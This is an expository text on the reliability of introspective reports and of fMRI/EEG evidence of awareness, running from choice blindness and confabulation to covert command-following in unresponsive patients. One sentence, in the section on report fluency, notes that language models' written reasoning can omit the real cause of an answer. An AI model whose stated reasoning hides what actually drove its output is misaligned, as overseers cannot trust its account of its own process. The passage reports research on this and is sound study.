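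Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was physically attractive, whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence them.

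The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where most people agree on what ought to count. But the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the real effects. On the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way.

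Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. A person can fail this demanding standard and still have access to her reasons. Someone who knows why she rated an applicant as intelligent will often give the same reason as an outsider, because it is the obvious one.

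### What group averages show about one person

Smith and Miller (1978) replied that these experiments measure causes in groups, which researchers then use to judge individuals. In the word-pair experiment, the cue raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave the expected word after seeing the cue would have given it anyway. A student who said "Tide" because her mother used it may have been right. Nobody can tell which students the cue influenced, including the students, who each saw only one version of the list and had nothing to compare it with.

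Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics. They reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their mental processes. Each of the original correlations compares only five average reports with five average effects. With so few points, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.86 and 0.90, by a standard approximation. The three low correlations are therefore poor evidence that the readers had no insight.

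Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this. They accepted that a planted cause may have been necessary for a choice without being the most important influence on it, so some people may have been right to name something else. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly.

Smith and Miller's objection applies less to the experiments in which the supposed cause had no effect. If the description of the crib had really increased the scene's impact for 86% of its readers, the average impact should have risen noticeably. But asking someone how a passage affected her suggests that it did, and she may agree out of politeness.

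*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking experiment, argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is the proper target of introspection. A shopper might accurately recall comparing the weave of the last pair with another and finding it finer. She would still not know that the pair's position made it seem finer, because that is a fact about how shoppers behave in general, which she could learn only by comparing many choices. If this is right, the stocking experiment is good evidence against asking people for the causes of their choices, but it doesn't show that they are unaware of what went through their minds.

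### An explanation from half a brain

*The Integrated Mind* (Gazzaniga and LeDoux, 1978) describes a case in which the experimenters knew what had caused a man's choice and knew that the part of his brain that controlled speech had no information about that cause. Surgeons had cut the nerve fibres connecting the two halves of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives visual input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and his left half controlled speech.

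While the patient looked straight ahead, the researchers flashed a picture of a chicken's claw on his right, where only the left hemisphere could see it, and a snowy scene on his left, where only the right hemisphere could. He then chose matching pictures from a set that both hemispheres could see. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which matched the snow. When the researchers asked why, he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

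The patient's speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so its explanation of the shovel could not have been a memory of the real reason. It had seen the claw and could see where the left hand was pointing, and its explanation connected the two. An onlooker with the same information might have made up the same story. The patient did not say he didn't know, and nothing suggests he was lying, so this is a clear case of confabulation.

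The ground truth is unusually good because it rests on anatomy rather than a group average. However, few people have had this operation, and they had severe epilepsy before it. The case proves that a person can invent a reason without noticing, but it can't show how often people with intact brains do so.

### Choice blindness

Experiments on choice blindness create a similar situation in healthy people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

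The researchers dropped two people who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly direct questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who now suspected something pick out the faces that might have been swapped. Counting every correct pick, even those by people who also picked faces that had not been swapped, brings the total to at most 26%. The swaps were no harder to spot when the two faces looked alike. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but still no more than 27% at the time, even when the faces were dissimilar.

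People who missed the swap explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Their explanations of swapped and genuine choices were about equally long, and raters who did not know which were which found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion. The one difference was that people commented on their own choice more often after a swap, usually to question their motives, but in only 5% of those explanations.

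Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. If a participant picks a blonde woman and then claims to have chosen her for her dark hair, the stated reason cannot be the real one, and this is clear from the single case, without a group average. Johansson and colleagues present this as the advance on earlier research. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, add that Nisbett and Wilson's article was among the most cited in consciousness research, yet nobody had built a research programme on it. They meant choice blindness to fill that gap.

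Other explanations reflected the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling. Many were too general to classify, since "she has a nice face" could apply to either photograph. The method also can't identify false reasons on ordinary trials, where people are holding the photograph they chose. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people normally invent their reasons and accurate reports are what need proving. Their results don't establish this, because accurate and invented reasons may look the same to an observer.

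People may also have forgotten the face they chose, or reasonably trusted the experimenter to hand them the right photograph. They would then be answering a slightly different question, namely what they liked about the woman in the picture. Their answer would still be a false report of why they chose, but the error would come from failing to check a memory rather than from being unable to introspect. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if told to look out for changes.

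In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided people in describing how they had chosen. With this help, people noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with 20.4% in the original experiment by the researchers' count. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware through specific mental acts.

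The improvement is large, but people can notice a swap just by remembering the face they picked. The questions may have helped by drawing their attention back to the details of that face or by making them more watchful. Neither would show that they had found the real causes of their preference. Researchers could test that by introducing a known cause, as in the stocking experiment, and checking whether guided people name it more often than unguided ones.

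Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) used a brain–computer interface to study how much a report comes from the decision itself and how much from false feedback. People who accepted the wrong outcome as their own were still monitoring the internal evidence behind their original decision, but that evidence influenced their reports less than the feedback did. Invented reports were most common when the internal evidence was weak and variable. The researchers conclude that a report combines both sources. This would explain why the same person catches one swap and misses another.

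### Carruthers and the interpretation of one's own mind

In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (National Humanities Center, 2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers applies a similar idea to self-knowledge in general. According to his interpretive sensory-access theory, people learn their own beliefs, decisions and preferences the way they learn other people's, by interpreting evidence. They have more evidence about themselves, because they can hear their own inner speech and see their own mental images, but they have no direct access to the attitudes behind that speech and those images.

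Philosophers of perception face a similar challenge from vision science, which finds a great deal of unconscious inference behind ordinary seeing. Many answer that a person can still see a tree directly, because "directly" describes the person's relation to the tree, not how the brain works. Carruthers argues that defenders of direct self-knowledge cannot use this answer, because they claim that knowing one's own mind differs in kind from knowing someone else's, and experiments can test whether the two work differently.

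According to Peters (2017), Carruthers supports the theory with research on confabulation. In some studies, people's posture or head nodding changed the attitudes they attributed to themselves. The participants didn't realise they were interpreting their own behaviour and felt that they simply knew what they thought. Carruthers infers that the feeling of knowing one's mind directly is not evidence that one does.

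That inference seems sound, but it doesn't establish the whole theory. If interpretation feels the same as direct access, people can't tell from the feeling which one they are using. Perhaps people have direct access in ordinary cases and fall back on interpretation when it fails. The split-brain patient fits either account, since his speaking hemisphere had nothing to access.

Most of the experiments are also about the causes of attitudes, while Carruthers's theory is about the attitudes themselves. Nobody disputes that the shoppers thought the right-hand stockings were the best. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows her own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. Carruthers's theory is compatible with this only if her advantage comes from extra evidence.

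A 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, comes closer to testing attitudes. High-school students stated their opinions on busing pupils to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, groups of like-minded students discussed the issue with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against their view. Most supporters of busing turned against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that the answers would be checked. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing, while a control group remembered their opinions accurately. The converted students seem to have inferred their old opinion from their new one. The experiment tested memory, though, and people can misremember a past opinion while knowing their current one.

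Choice blindness is the best evidence for Carruthers's view, because people accept a preference that is not theirs moments after forming the real one. Yet they noticed up to a quarter of the swaps, and some of their explanations described the face they had really chosen. Carruthers can say that these people remembered what the face looked like and interpreted that memory. The internal evidence that Rebouillat and colleagues detected could be harder for him to explain if it turns out not to be sensory. For now, the experiments support the weaker claim that people often interpret themselves without noticing, and that a confident statement of a preference may be one of those interpretations.

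### Reports of attended content

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report information while they are attending to it, or soon afterwards. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can say "144" when she reaches it, and an experimenter can check whether that number is a sensible step towards the answer. If the experimenter asks why she multiplied by 6 first, she may never have thought about it and have to construct a reason. On this view, most of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson collected came from asking people about things they had never attended to.

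The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish the contents of thought from the processes that produce them, and they accept that a person knows what she is attending to and what sensations she has. They describe an acquaintance who insisted that he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That may well be an accurate report of what came to mind, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

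Reports about the causes of a choice are the least trustworthy, especially when the cause is something like position or order of appearance, which nobody would think of as a reason. They are somewhat better when the person was following a learned rule. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers are partly right about how much weight they give to different pieces of information, although Nisbett and Wilson suspect that they may be remembering their training. Reports of recent choices and preferences are more trustworthy. They can be accurate, but people will often accept a false record in place of their own memory. Reports of what someone is attending to at the moment are the most trustworthy of the three kinds.

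Even people's reports of their current experience can be wrong. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Hurlburt and colleagues, who sample people's thoughts with a random beeper, argue that people are often badly mistaken about the character of their own experience until they have practiced describing it. But they distinguish questions about content, such as whether Susan was picturing her boyfriend and his mother when the beep sounded, from questions about cause, such as whether she pictured them because she thinks they depend on each other too much. Susan could have observed the answer only to the first question at that moment. They also note that Nisbett and Wilson never claimed to have tested people who were interrupted mid-thought and coached in introspection by an experimenter.

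A listener can't tell whether a report is reliable from how fluent it is. People readily explain why they like someone, but they usually can't say how they remembered a name. Nisbett and Wilson argue that this is because a culture supplies plenty of ready-made reasons for liking people and none for remembering names. A fluent report therefore shows that a plausible explanation was available, which may not be the real one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare this human gap between explanation and process to the written reasoning of language models, which can omit the real cause of an answer.

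People's confidence in their reports is also a poor guide to accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would feel most certain when there were few possible causes and the obvious one was highly plausible, even if it had played no part. In the experiment with faces, people were as certain about choices they had not made as about those they had, and Rebouillat and colleagues found that people were more confident in invented reports. Before learning about the trick, 84% of the people who missed every swap said they would have noticed one.

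## Brain scans and EEG in patients who cannot respond

Unlike people in the experiments on choice, who could always give an answer, even if it was wrong, some people with severe brain injuries can give none. Patients in a coma keep their eyes closed, and nobody can wake them. Patients in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show small, inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes, and some occasionally obey a command.

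Doctors make these diagnoses from behaviour, so a patient who is aware but cannot move may look unaware. The standard research test, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, includes simple instructions such as moving a hand, and a patient who follows an instruction on three out of four tries counts as aware. Without a standardised test, doctors may misjudge as many as 40% of long-term patients (Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen, 2019, *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*).

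Researchers have therefore given patients instructions that they can carry out without moving, and looked for the response in a brain recording. They use the term cognitive motor dissociation for brain responses to commands in a patient who shows no behavioural response to them. (Most of the experts surveyed by Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, preferred "covert awareness".)

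### Imagining tennis

Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2006) introduced the method in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*. Their patient was a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a road accident five months earlier. They asked her during an fMRI session to imagine playing tennis and, in another part of the session, to imagine walking through the rooms of her house.

Gibson, Fernández-Espejo and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness*, used the same two tasks. Participants alternated thirty seconds of imagery with thirty seconds of rest, five times. The researchers then looked for voxels whose signal rose during imagery and fell during rest, allowing for the lag in the fMRI signal, and checked whether those voxels lay where healthy volunteers show activity. Imagining tennis normally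 activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. Imagining a walk through the house normally activates regions that process places, including the parahippocampal gyrus. A chance rise in signal is unlikely to appear in the right region for each task.

The woman's activity in both tasks was nearly indistinguishable from that of the volunteers. Owen and colleagues concluded that she had understood the instructions and decided to cooperate, and was therefore aware.

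Other tests need no cooperation from the patient. A classifier can learn to tell conscious from unconscious patients by their resting EEG, but it learns from doctors' bedside diagnoses of earlier patients. Rohaut and colleagues point out that it will therefore be no better than those diagnoses, which are known to be imprecise. A command test avoids this problem because the researchers know which instruction they gave and when. They also analyse each patient separately, so the result does not depend on a group average. For these reasons, Rohaut and colleagues regard responses to command as the most convincing evidence of hidden consciousness.

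Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues gave the two imagery tasks to 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège for *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010). Five patients produced the expected activity. When the researchers re-examined those five at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three, so a more careful examination could have found some of what the scanner detected.

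With one man, they used the two tasks as a code, tennis for "yes" and the house for "no". They asked him six questions about his life, such as whether his father had a certain name. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of them, and for the sixth there was too little activity to interpret. Random answers to five yes/no questions would all be correct one time in 32. Nobody could communicate with him at the bedside.

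### EEG at the bedside

Few hospitals can scan such patients routinely, and moving them is risky, but EEG equipment is cheap and portable. Imagining a movement changes the strength of certain rhythms over the brain's motor areas, so researchers can try to train a classifier to tell EEG recorded during imagery from other EEG.

Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2011) asked 16 patients in a vegetative state to imagine moving their right hand or their toes, and reported that three (19%) followed the command. Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the recordings and found that the result depended on treating the trials within a block as independent. EEG drifts as a patient becomes drowsy or shifts position, so trials recorded close together tend to resemble each other whatever the patient is doing. Treating such trials as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A classifier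 that is right on 60 of 100 independent trials is two standard errors above chance. If the trials instead come in ten groups of ten, and the classifier is right or wrong on each group as a whole, there are in effect only ten observations, and the same 60% is about 0.6 standard errors above chance.

One remedy for slow drift is to mix the instructions, so that the drift affects all of them alike. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, gave a man who had been in a vegetative state for 12 years instructions, in nearly random order, to try to move his left hand, try to move his right hand, or relax. A classifier distinguished "left hand" from "relax" with up to 67% accuracy, reliably above chance, but could not reliably distinguish "right hand" from "relax".

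Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) brought the method into intensive care, where families and doctors often decide within days whether to continue life support. They asked 104 unresponsive patients to keep opening and closing a hand and then to stop, and trained a classifier to distinguish the EEG after the two commands. The classifier succeeded in 16 patients (15%), typically a few days after the injury. A year later, 7 of those 16 (44%) could manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of the 84 other patients the researchers could follow up (14%).

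This is evidence that the positive results carry information, because random ones would not predict recovery. It is weaker evidence that the patients were aware, because a less damaged brain may both produce EEG that a classifier separates more easily and be more likely to recover.

### One in four patients at six centres

These early studies were small, and most took place at a single hospital. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 353 adults tested at six centres between 2006 and 2023. About two thirds of these patients had appeared in earlier publications, so the pooled study is not an independent replication.

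Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) had a positive fMRI or EEG result. The rate was 20% (28 of 140) among patients in a coma or a vegetative state and 32% (32 of 101) among minimally conscious patients who did not follow commands. Many people summarise the 25% as one in four vegetative patients, although it includes the minimally conscious group.

The other 112 patients responded to commands at the bedside or spoke intelligibly, but only 43 of them (38%) had a positive result. The tests therefore missed 69 patients who had shown that they understood language. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the imagery tasks are harder than the bedside ones, since a patient must remember an instruction and follow it for several minutes, and that the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

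The share of patients who tested positive depended heavily on how the centres tested them. The table gives Bodien and colleagues' counts and percentages calculated from those counts.

| Tests received | Positive among patients who did not follow commands | Positive among patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
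| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |

Using two tests gives aware patients a second chance to respond, but it also makes a false positive more likely in unaware patients. If the positive rates of 18% and 13% were independent, about 29% of the unresponsive patients who had both tests would have been positive on at least one, compared with the observed 46%. Perhaps the centres that could do both tests also saw more promising patients.

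The proportion of positive patients varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The centres recruited differently, used different tasks and analysed the data in different ways, and Bodien and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply elsewhere. The patients were also not typical, because those tested long after their injury had all survived it and had access to a specialist centre.

The fMRI and EEG results agreed little more often than chance would produce. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.02 and 0.04. But two insensitive tests would often disagree even if neither ever gave a false positive. Suppose half the patients were aware, fMRI detected 31% of them and EEG 22%, as in the right-hand column of the table, and the misses were unrelated. Kappa would then be only about 0.15. No more than 122 patients had both tests, so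 the margin of error would be at least that large, and a value near zero would be unsurprising.

The six patients whom Gibson and colleagues tested in both ways show the kind of disagreement that lies behind such a number.

| Patient | Diagnosis | Follows commands at bedside | fMRI, house | fMRI, tennis | EEG, squeezing a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vegetative | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Vegetative | No | No | No | No |
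| 3 | Minimally conscious | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Minimally conscious | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Vegetative | No | No | No | No |
| 6 | Vegetative | No | Yes | No | No |

Patient 3 obeyed commands at the bedside on every examination but failed both fMRI tasks. Patients 4 and 6 responded when asked to imagine their house but not when asked to imagine moving, which Gibson and colleagues attribute in at least one case to damage in the motor areas. Patient 4 counted as positive only after the researchers lowered the significance threshold, as they did for every patient who had no significant activity at the strict level.

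### Recordings without commands

When fMRI and EEG disagree, we can't tell from that alone whether one test missed a response or the other found one that wasn't there. Running a test on recordings made when nobody gave any commands measures its false positives directly. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues did this in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, a preprint published in November 2026. They rebuilt ten published EEG analyses from the original descriptions and, where available, the original code. They then ran each analysis on ordinary clinical recordings from 974 patients as if the commands in its schedule had been given, so any positive result was false. The check resembles the null blocks that Kolisnyk and colleagues want for image reconstruction.

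Seven of the ten analyses called between 0% and 6.9% of patients positive. The others called far more:

- Goldfine 2011, which compares the strength of EEG rhythms after a command with their strength at rest, called 23.3% positive, although its stated error rate is 5%.
- du Bois 2026, which decides whether a patient should start training on a brain–computer interface, called 22.2%.
- Guger 2018, which asks whether a patient is attending to one of several vibrations on the skin, called 13.8%.

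The pattern held in 730 new patients after Gorenshtein and colleagues had fixed all their rules. Across the three analyses, between 11.5% and 27.3% of patients who were comatose 24 hours after a cardiac arrest tested positive.

The causes differed. The Guger 2018 threshold is lenient, since a classifier guessing among eight options would reach it about 12% of the time. The du Bois 2026 rule searches many settings and time points for the best accuracy, and the best of many tries is high by luck. The Goldfine 2011 analysis underestimates how much the signal varies by itself, because it turns the EEG after each command into several overlapping estimates and treats them as independent, although they come from the same few seconds of brain activity. Allowing for the overlap typically made the variance about four times as large.

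Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this by treating each command as a single observation. This lowered the false-call rate in the new patients from 22.9% to 0.8%. The corrected test still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting, compared with 98.4% before. The fault that Goldfine found in Cruse's analysis and the one that Gorenshtein found in Goldfine's both come from counting related measurements as separate evidence.

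Repeated testing makes this problem worse. Among 639 patients with enough EEG data for seven runs, the share with at least one positive result under the Guger 2018 rule rose from 14.1% after one run to 62.9% after seven.

These rates depend on details that the original publications often left out. A second version of the du Bois 2026 analysis, written from the same text, classified 96.0% of one set of recordings as positive, compared with 26.5% for the first version. When a publication left a choice open, Gorenshtein and colleagues used the option that gave the fewest false calls, so their rates may be too low for laboratories that chose differently. The original researchers have not reviewed these reconstructions of their analyses, and some current laboratories use improved versions.

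### What this means for the 25% figure

Bodien and colleagues cite Goldfine 2011, Cruse 2011, Edlow 2017 and Claassen 2019 for the EEG methods at their centres. Only Goldfine 2011 had a high false-call rate. Claassen 2019 called 6.9% of the first set of patients positive and 3.4% of the second, and Cruse 2011 and Edlow 2017 were also among the seven with low rates. Cruse 2011 called about 2% positive in the new recordings, which is four times the rate its rule implies but still low.

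The 60 positive results do not all depend on EEG, since 11 patients were tested only with fMRI, which Gorenshtein and colleagues did not test, 13 only with EEG, and 36 with both. The Goldfine analysis had a false-positive rate of 23.3%, so it would have called about 24 of the 101 unresponsive patients tested only with EEG positive even if none of them was aware. The centres found 13, so they are unlikely to have used an analysis with that error rate on everyone. However, the same analysis had a false-positive rate of 11.5% after cardiac arrest, and at that rate false positives alone would have produced about 12. Bodien and colleagues do not say in the article how many patients each analysis classified, so readers cannot work out from it how many of the 13 to discount.

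They also kept each patient's best result from the first day of testing, and could not determine how many poorer results this excluded. Gorenshtein and colleagues' experiment with repeated runs shows that such a rule can increase false positives unless the threshold allows for it.

The preprint therefore gives no reason to discard the finding that some unresponsive patients follow commands. The 25% figure measures how often the tests came back positive and is poor evidence of how many patients are aware.

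### What a positive result means for one patient

A family wants to know how likely it is that the patient is aware. By Bayes' rule, as with the face decoder earlier, this depends on how common awareness is among such patients as well as on the test's error rates. If 150 of every 1,000 unresponsive patients are aware and the test detects 38% of them, it gives 57 correct positives. The table shows how many of the other 850 patients the test would wrongly identify as aware at different false-call rates.

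| False-call rate | False positives | Chance that a positive result means awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (corrected Goldfine analysis, new patients) | 7 | 89% |
| 5% (common benchmark) | 43 | 57% |
| 11.5% (published Goldfine analysis, after cardiac arrest) | 98 | 37% |
| 23.3% (published Goldfine analysis, clinical EEG) | 198 | 22% |

The inputs come from different studies. The 15% is roughly the share of intensive care patients who tested positive in Claassen's study, which is not the same as the share who were aware. The 38% combines fMRI and EEG results from Bodien and colleagues' responsive patients, whose awareness may have been easier or harder to detect than that of unresponsive patients. The false-call rates come from EEG alone, mostly in people with no disorder of consciousness. The example also assumes that correcting the Goldfine analysis leaves the detection rate unchanged.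 These percentages are not suitable for use with real patients.

In the bottom row, 255 of the 1,000 patients test positive, about a quarter, which matches Bodien and colleagues' figure. Most of the methods they cite had much lower false-call rates than the 23% in this row, so the match doesn't mean that their centres had that rate. With a 5% false-call rate and the same 38% detection rate, about 60% of patients would have to be aware for a quarter to test positive. The same figure is therefore compatible with either 15% or 60% of unresponsive patients being aware, depending on the false-call rate.

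### Whether following a command shows consciousness

Even a genuine response to a command might not show that the patient is conscious. After the 2006 study, Nachev and Husain, and separately Greenberg, suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity automatically. The brain processes many words without conscious attention, so a word associated with movement might activate a motor area in an unconscious patient. Owen and colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that additional data and earlier imaging studies ruled this out.

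The timing makes their answer plausible. A single word should produce a brief response, but the imagery tasks require activity that lasts for half a minute and stops at the instruction to rest. In a more direct test, Cruse and colleagues had six healthy volunteers hear the commands but deliberately ignore them and let their minds wander, and found no positive results. That is reassuring, but with only six people, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 39%.

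Detecting false positives caused by the words themselves requires a control group that hears the instructions and doesn't follow them. Ideally, this group would be patients known to be unconscious, but nobody has a way to identify such patients. EEG recorded without commands can't replace this control because it can only be used to detect false positives caused by ordinary brain fluctuations and the statistical analysis.

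A more sceptical critic accepts that the patient followed the command but denies that this requires consciousness. People can guess correctly about masked pictures that they report not seeing, so perhaps an injured brain could also understand an instruction and act on it without any experience. The usual reply is that doctors already treat following a command, such as squeezing a hand when asked, as proof of awareness. Rohaut and colleagues describe the imagery tests as extensions of this bedside examination, so a sceptic who rejects the scan as evidence should, to be consistent, also reject the hand squeeze.

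That reply shows that the two kinds of evidence are about equally good, but not that following a command requires consciousness. *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, an ethical analysis of how doctors detect consciousness, notes that attributing consciousness to another person is always an inference, because nobody can share another's experience. It prefers the word "indicator" to "criterion", partly because "criterion" suggests a clear threshold.

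What a patient's response shows about consciousness depends on which sense of the word is meant. Philosophers call information "access conscious" when a person can use it to reason, speak and act, and Rohaut and colleagues' working definition is close to this. A patient who hears an instruction, remembers it and carries it out for several minutes, stopping and starting on cue, clearly has this kind of access to it. The patient may still have a very limited inner life. In Hawkins (2026), *Can she hear me?*, a palliative care specialist describes families asking questions such as whether the patient is in pain or suffering. A response to "imagine playing tennis" doesn't answer these questions.

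The sceptical objection matters little in practice, because it applies equally to conclusions about people whom everyone regards as conscious. Doctors should worry instead about the statistical doubts, because a change in EEG power is harder to see than a hand squeeze.

### A way to report

In cognitive motor dissociation, the brain recording contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, which was inferred from the patient's lack of movement. Unlike the viewers in the masking experiments, the patient has given no report that the recording could contradict.

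The brain activity is better understood as a report, since a patient who imagines tennis when asked is signalling by the only means available. Rathkopf and colleagues do not count coded answers as mind reading, and their reason applies equally to the man who answered Monti's questions. The researchers decoded his imagery, but they believed the answers because he had chosen them and because most could be checked against facts about his life.

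Brain activity that needs no cooperation from the patient differs from activity produced by following instructions. The face-specific activity in Kolisnyk and colleagues' vegetative patient was a reaction to a picture, and the patient was not using it to communicate. Rohaut and colleagues likewise put patients whose brains respond to speech, but not to instructions, in a separate category.

There are two reasons to hesitate over this reading. First, the researcher decides beforehand what the "message" in a simple command test is, so the patient chooses none of its content. The patient can still choose whether to comply, though, and the test detects that choice. The second reason is more serious. A person who presses a button can see whether the experimenter has understood, but a patient cannot correct a misreading. If an analysis classifies 23% of recordings without commands as positive,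 researchers who rely on it will attribute messages to people who sent none.

The evidence also suggests that communication through brain activity is more limited than the yes/no experiment implies. To answer a question, a patient must produce two patterns of activity that researchers can tell apart. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that the Goldfine analysis separated imagery from rest very well in stroke patients. But when they compared left-hand with right-hand imagery in 47 patients, the analysis classed only 10.6% as positive, little more than the 7.7% it found when the labels were scrambled. Detecting a difference from rest may show only that a patient is engaged in some task, which would be enough to show awareness but would not let researchers tell "yes" from "no".

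Reading the recording as a report therefore seems right, provided the researchers have shown that the signal exists. This reading also explains why Hawkins wants doctors to use these tools for communication as well as diagnosis. She cautions that patients tire and lose attention, and that yes/no answers allow very little of the discussion that informed consent requires.

### Why a negative result shows little

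If the activity is a report, a patient may fail to give one for many reasons, some of which Rohaut and colleagues list. The patient may be deaf, speak another language or have lost the ability to understand speech. She may be sedated, in pain, delirious or uninterested, or may forget the instruction before she can carry it out. A patient's awareness can also come and go during the day.

Healthy people sometimes fail these tests as well. Bodien and colleagues' centres had checked their methods on small groups of healthy participants, and between 70% and 100% tested positive. One of the analyses that Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt classified only 9 of 47 awake stroke patients as positive when they were asked to imagine moving a hand, although nobody could verify that all of them had tried.

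The clearest case comes from a study by Bardin and colleagues, which Hawkins describes. Three patients failed an fMRI test of imagined movement, and one of them later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Her memory could be mistaken, but her report is better evidence of her effort than the negative scan.

Despite such cases, a review by Egawa, Ader and Claassen (2024), *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, labels patients "true negatives" if they show no understanding of language at the bedside and no response on fMRI or EEG. Both tests can fail for the same reason, such as deafness, so their agreement does not confirm that these negatives are true.

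In the worked example, a negative result should change a doctor's mind only a little. At a 5% false-call rate, about 900 of the 1,000 patients test negative, and 93 of those are aware, so a negative result lowers the probability of awareness only from 15% to about 10%. Cruse and colleagues say it is properly a null result, which leaves the question open, rather than a negative finding.

Hawkins concludes that doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious, whatever the scan shows, and should consider treating them for pain. She worries that families and clinicians may stop treating a patient as a person once a scan shows no sign of consciousness. The presumption has drawbacks, since strong pain relief can reduce alertness and slow rehabilitation, but a failed imagery test is no reason to abandon it.

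## Decoding dreams and other spontaneous thoughts

Researchers who tested unresponsive patients knew which instruction they had given and when. But dream researchers don't choose what a sleeper dreams about, and a dream has no stimulus they could photograph or replay. They can score a dream decoder only against what the sleeper remembers after the dream ends, and that memory is often poor.

A partial way round this is to teach people to associate sounds with particular pictures, then play the sounds while they sleep. The experimenter then knows which memory each sound should have prompted, but not whether the sleeper dreamt about it.

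### Waking people at sleep onset

Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep*, scanned three men with fMRI while they slept and tried to decode what they were seeing. Rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage richest in dreams, usually starts about 90 minutes after a person falls asleep, so collecting hundreds of REM dreams in a scanner would take a very long time. But people also have dream-like experiences as they fall asleep, as Horikawa and Kamitani explain in *睡眠中の脳活動パターンからの夢の内容の解読*, a summary in Japanese. The team therefore woke the men after two or three minutes, when the EEG showed a pattern that often accompanies dreaming.

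Each man spent about 30 seconds describing what he had just been seeing, then went back to sleep. The researchers repeated this until they had at least 200 visual reports from each man. In one report, the man had hidden a key somewhere between a chair and a bed, and somebody had taken it.

A decoder can't be scored against free descriptions like this, so the researchers simplified them. They picked out the nouns for objects and scenes, translated them into English and used WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, to merge related words. "Boy" and "man" became "male", and "automobile" and "bus" became "car". This left about 20 common categories for each man, and the researchers recorded which ones each report contained.

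They then collected pictures of each category from the web and scanned the same men looking at them while awake. They used these scans to train classifiers to tell two categories apart, such as male and car. To test the classifiers on dreams, they applied them to the nine seconds of activity before each awakening and checked whether the output matched what the man then reported.

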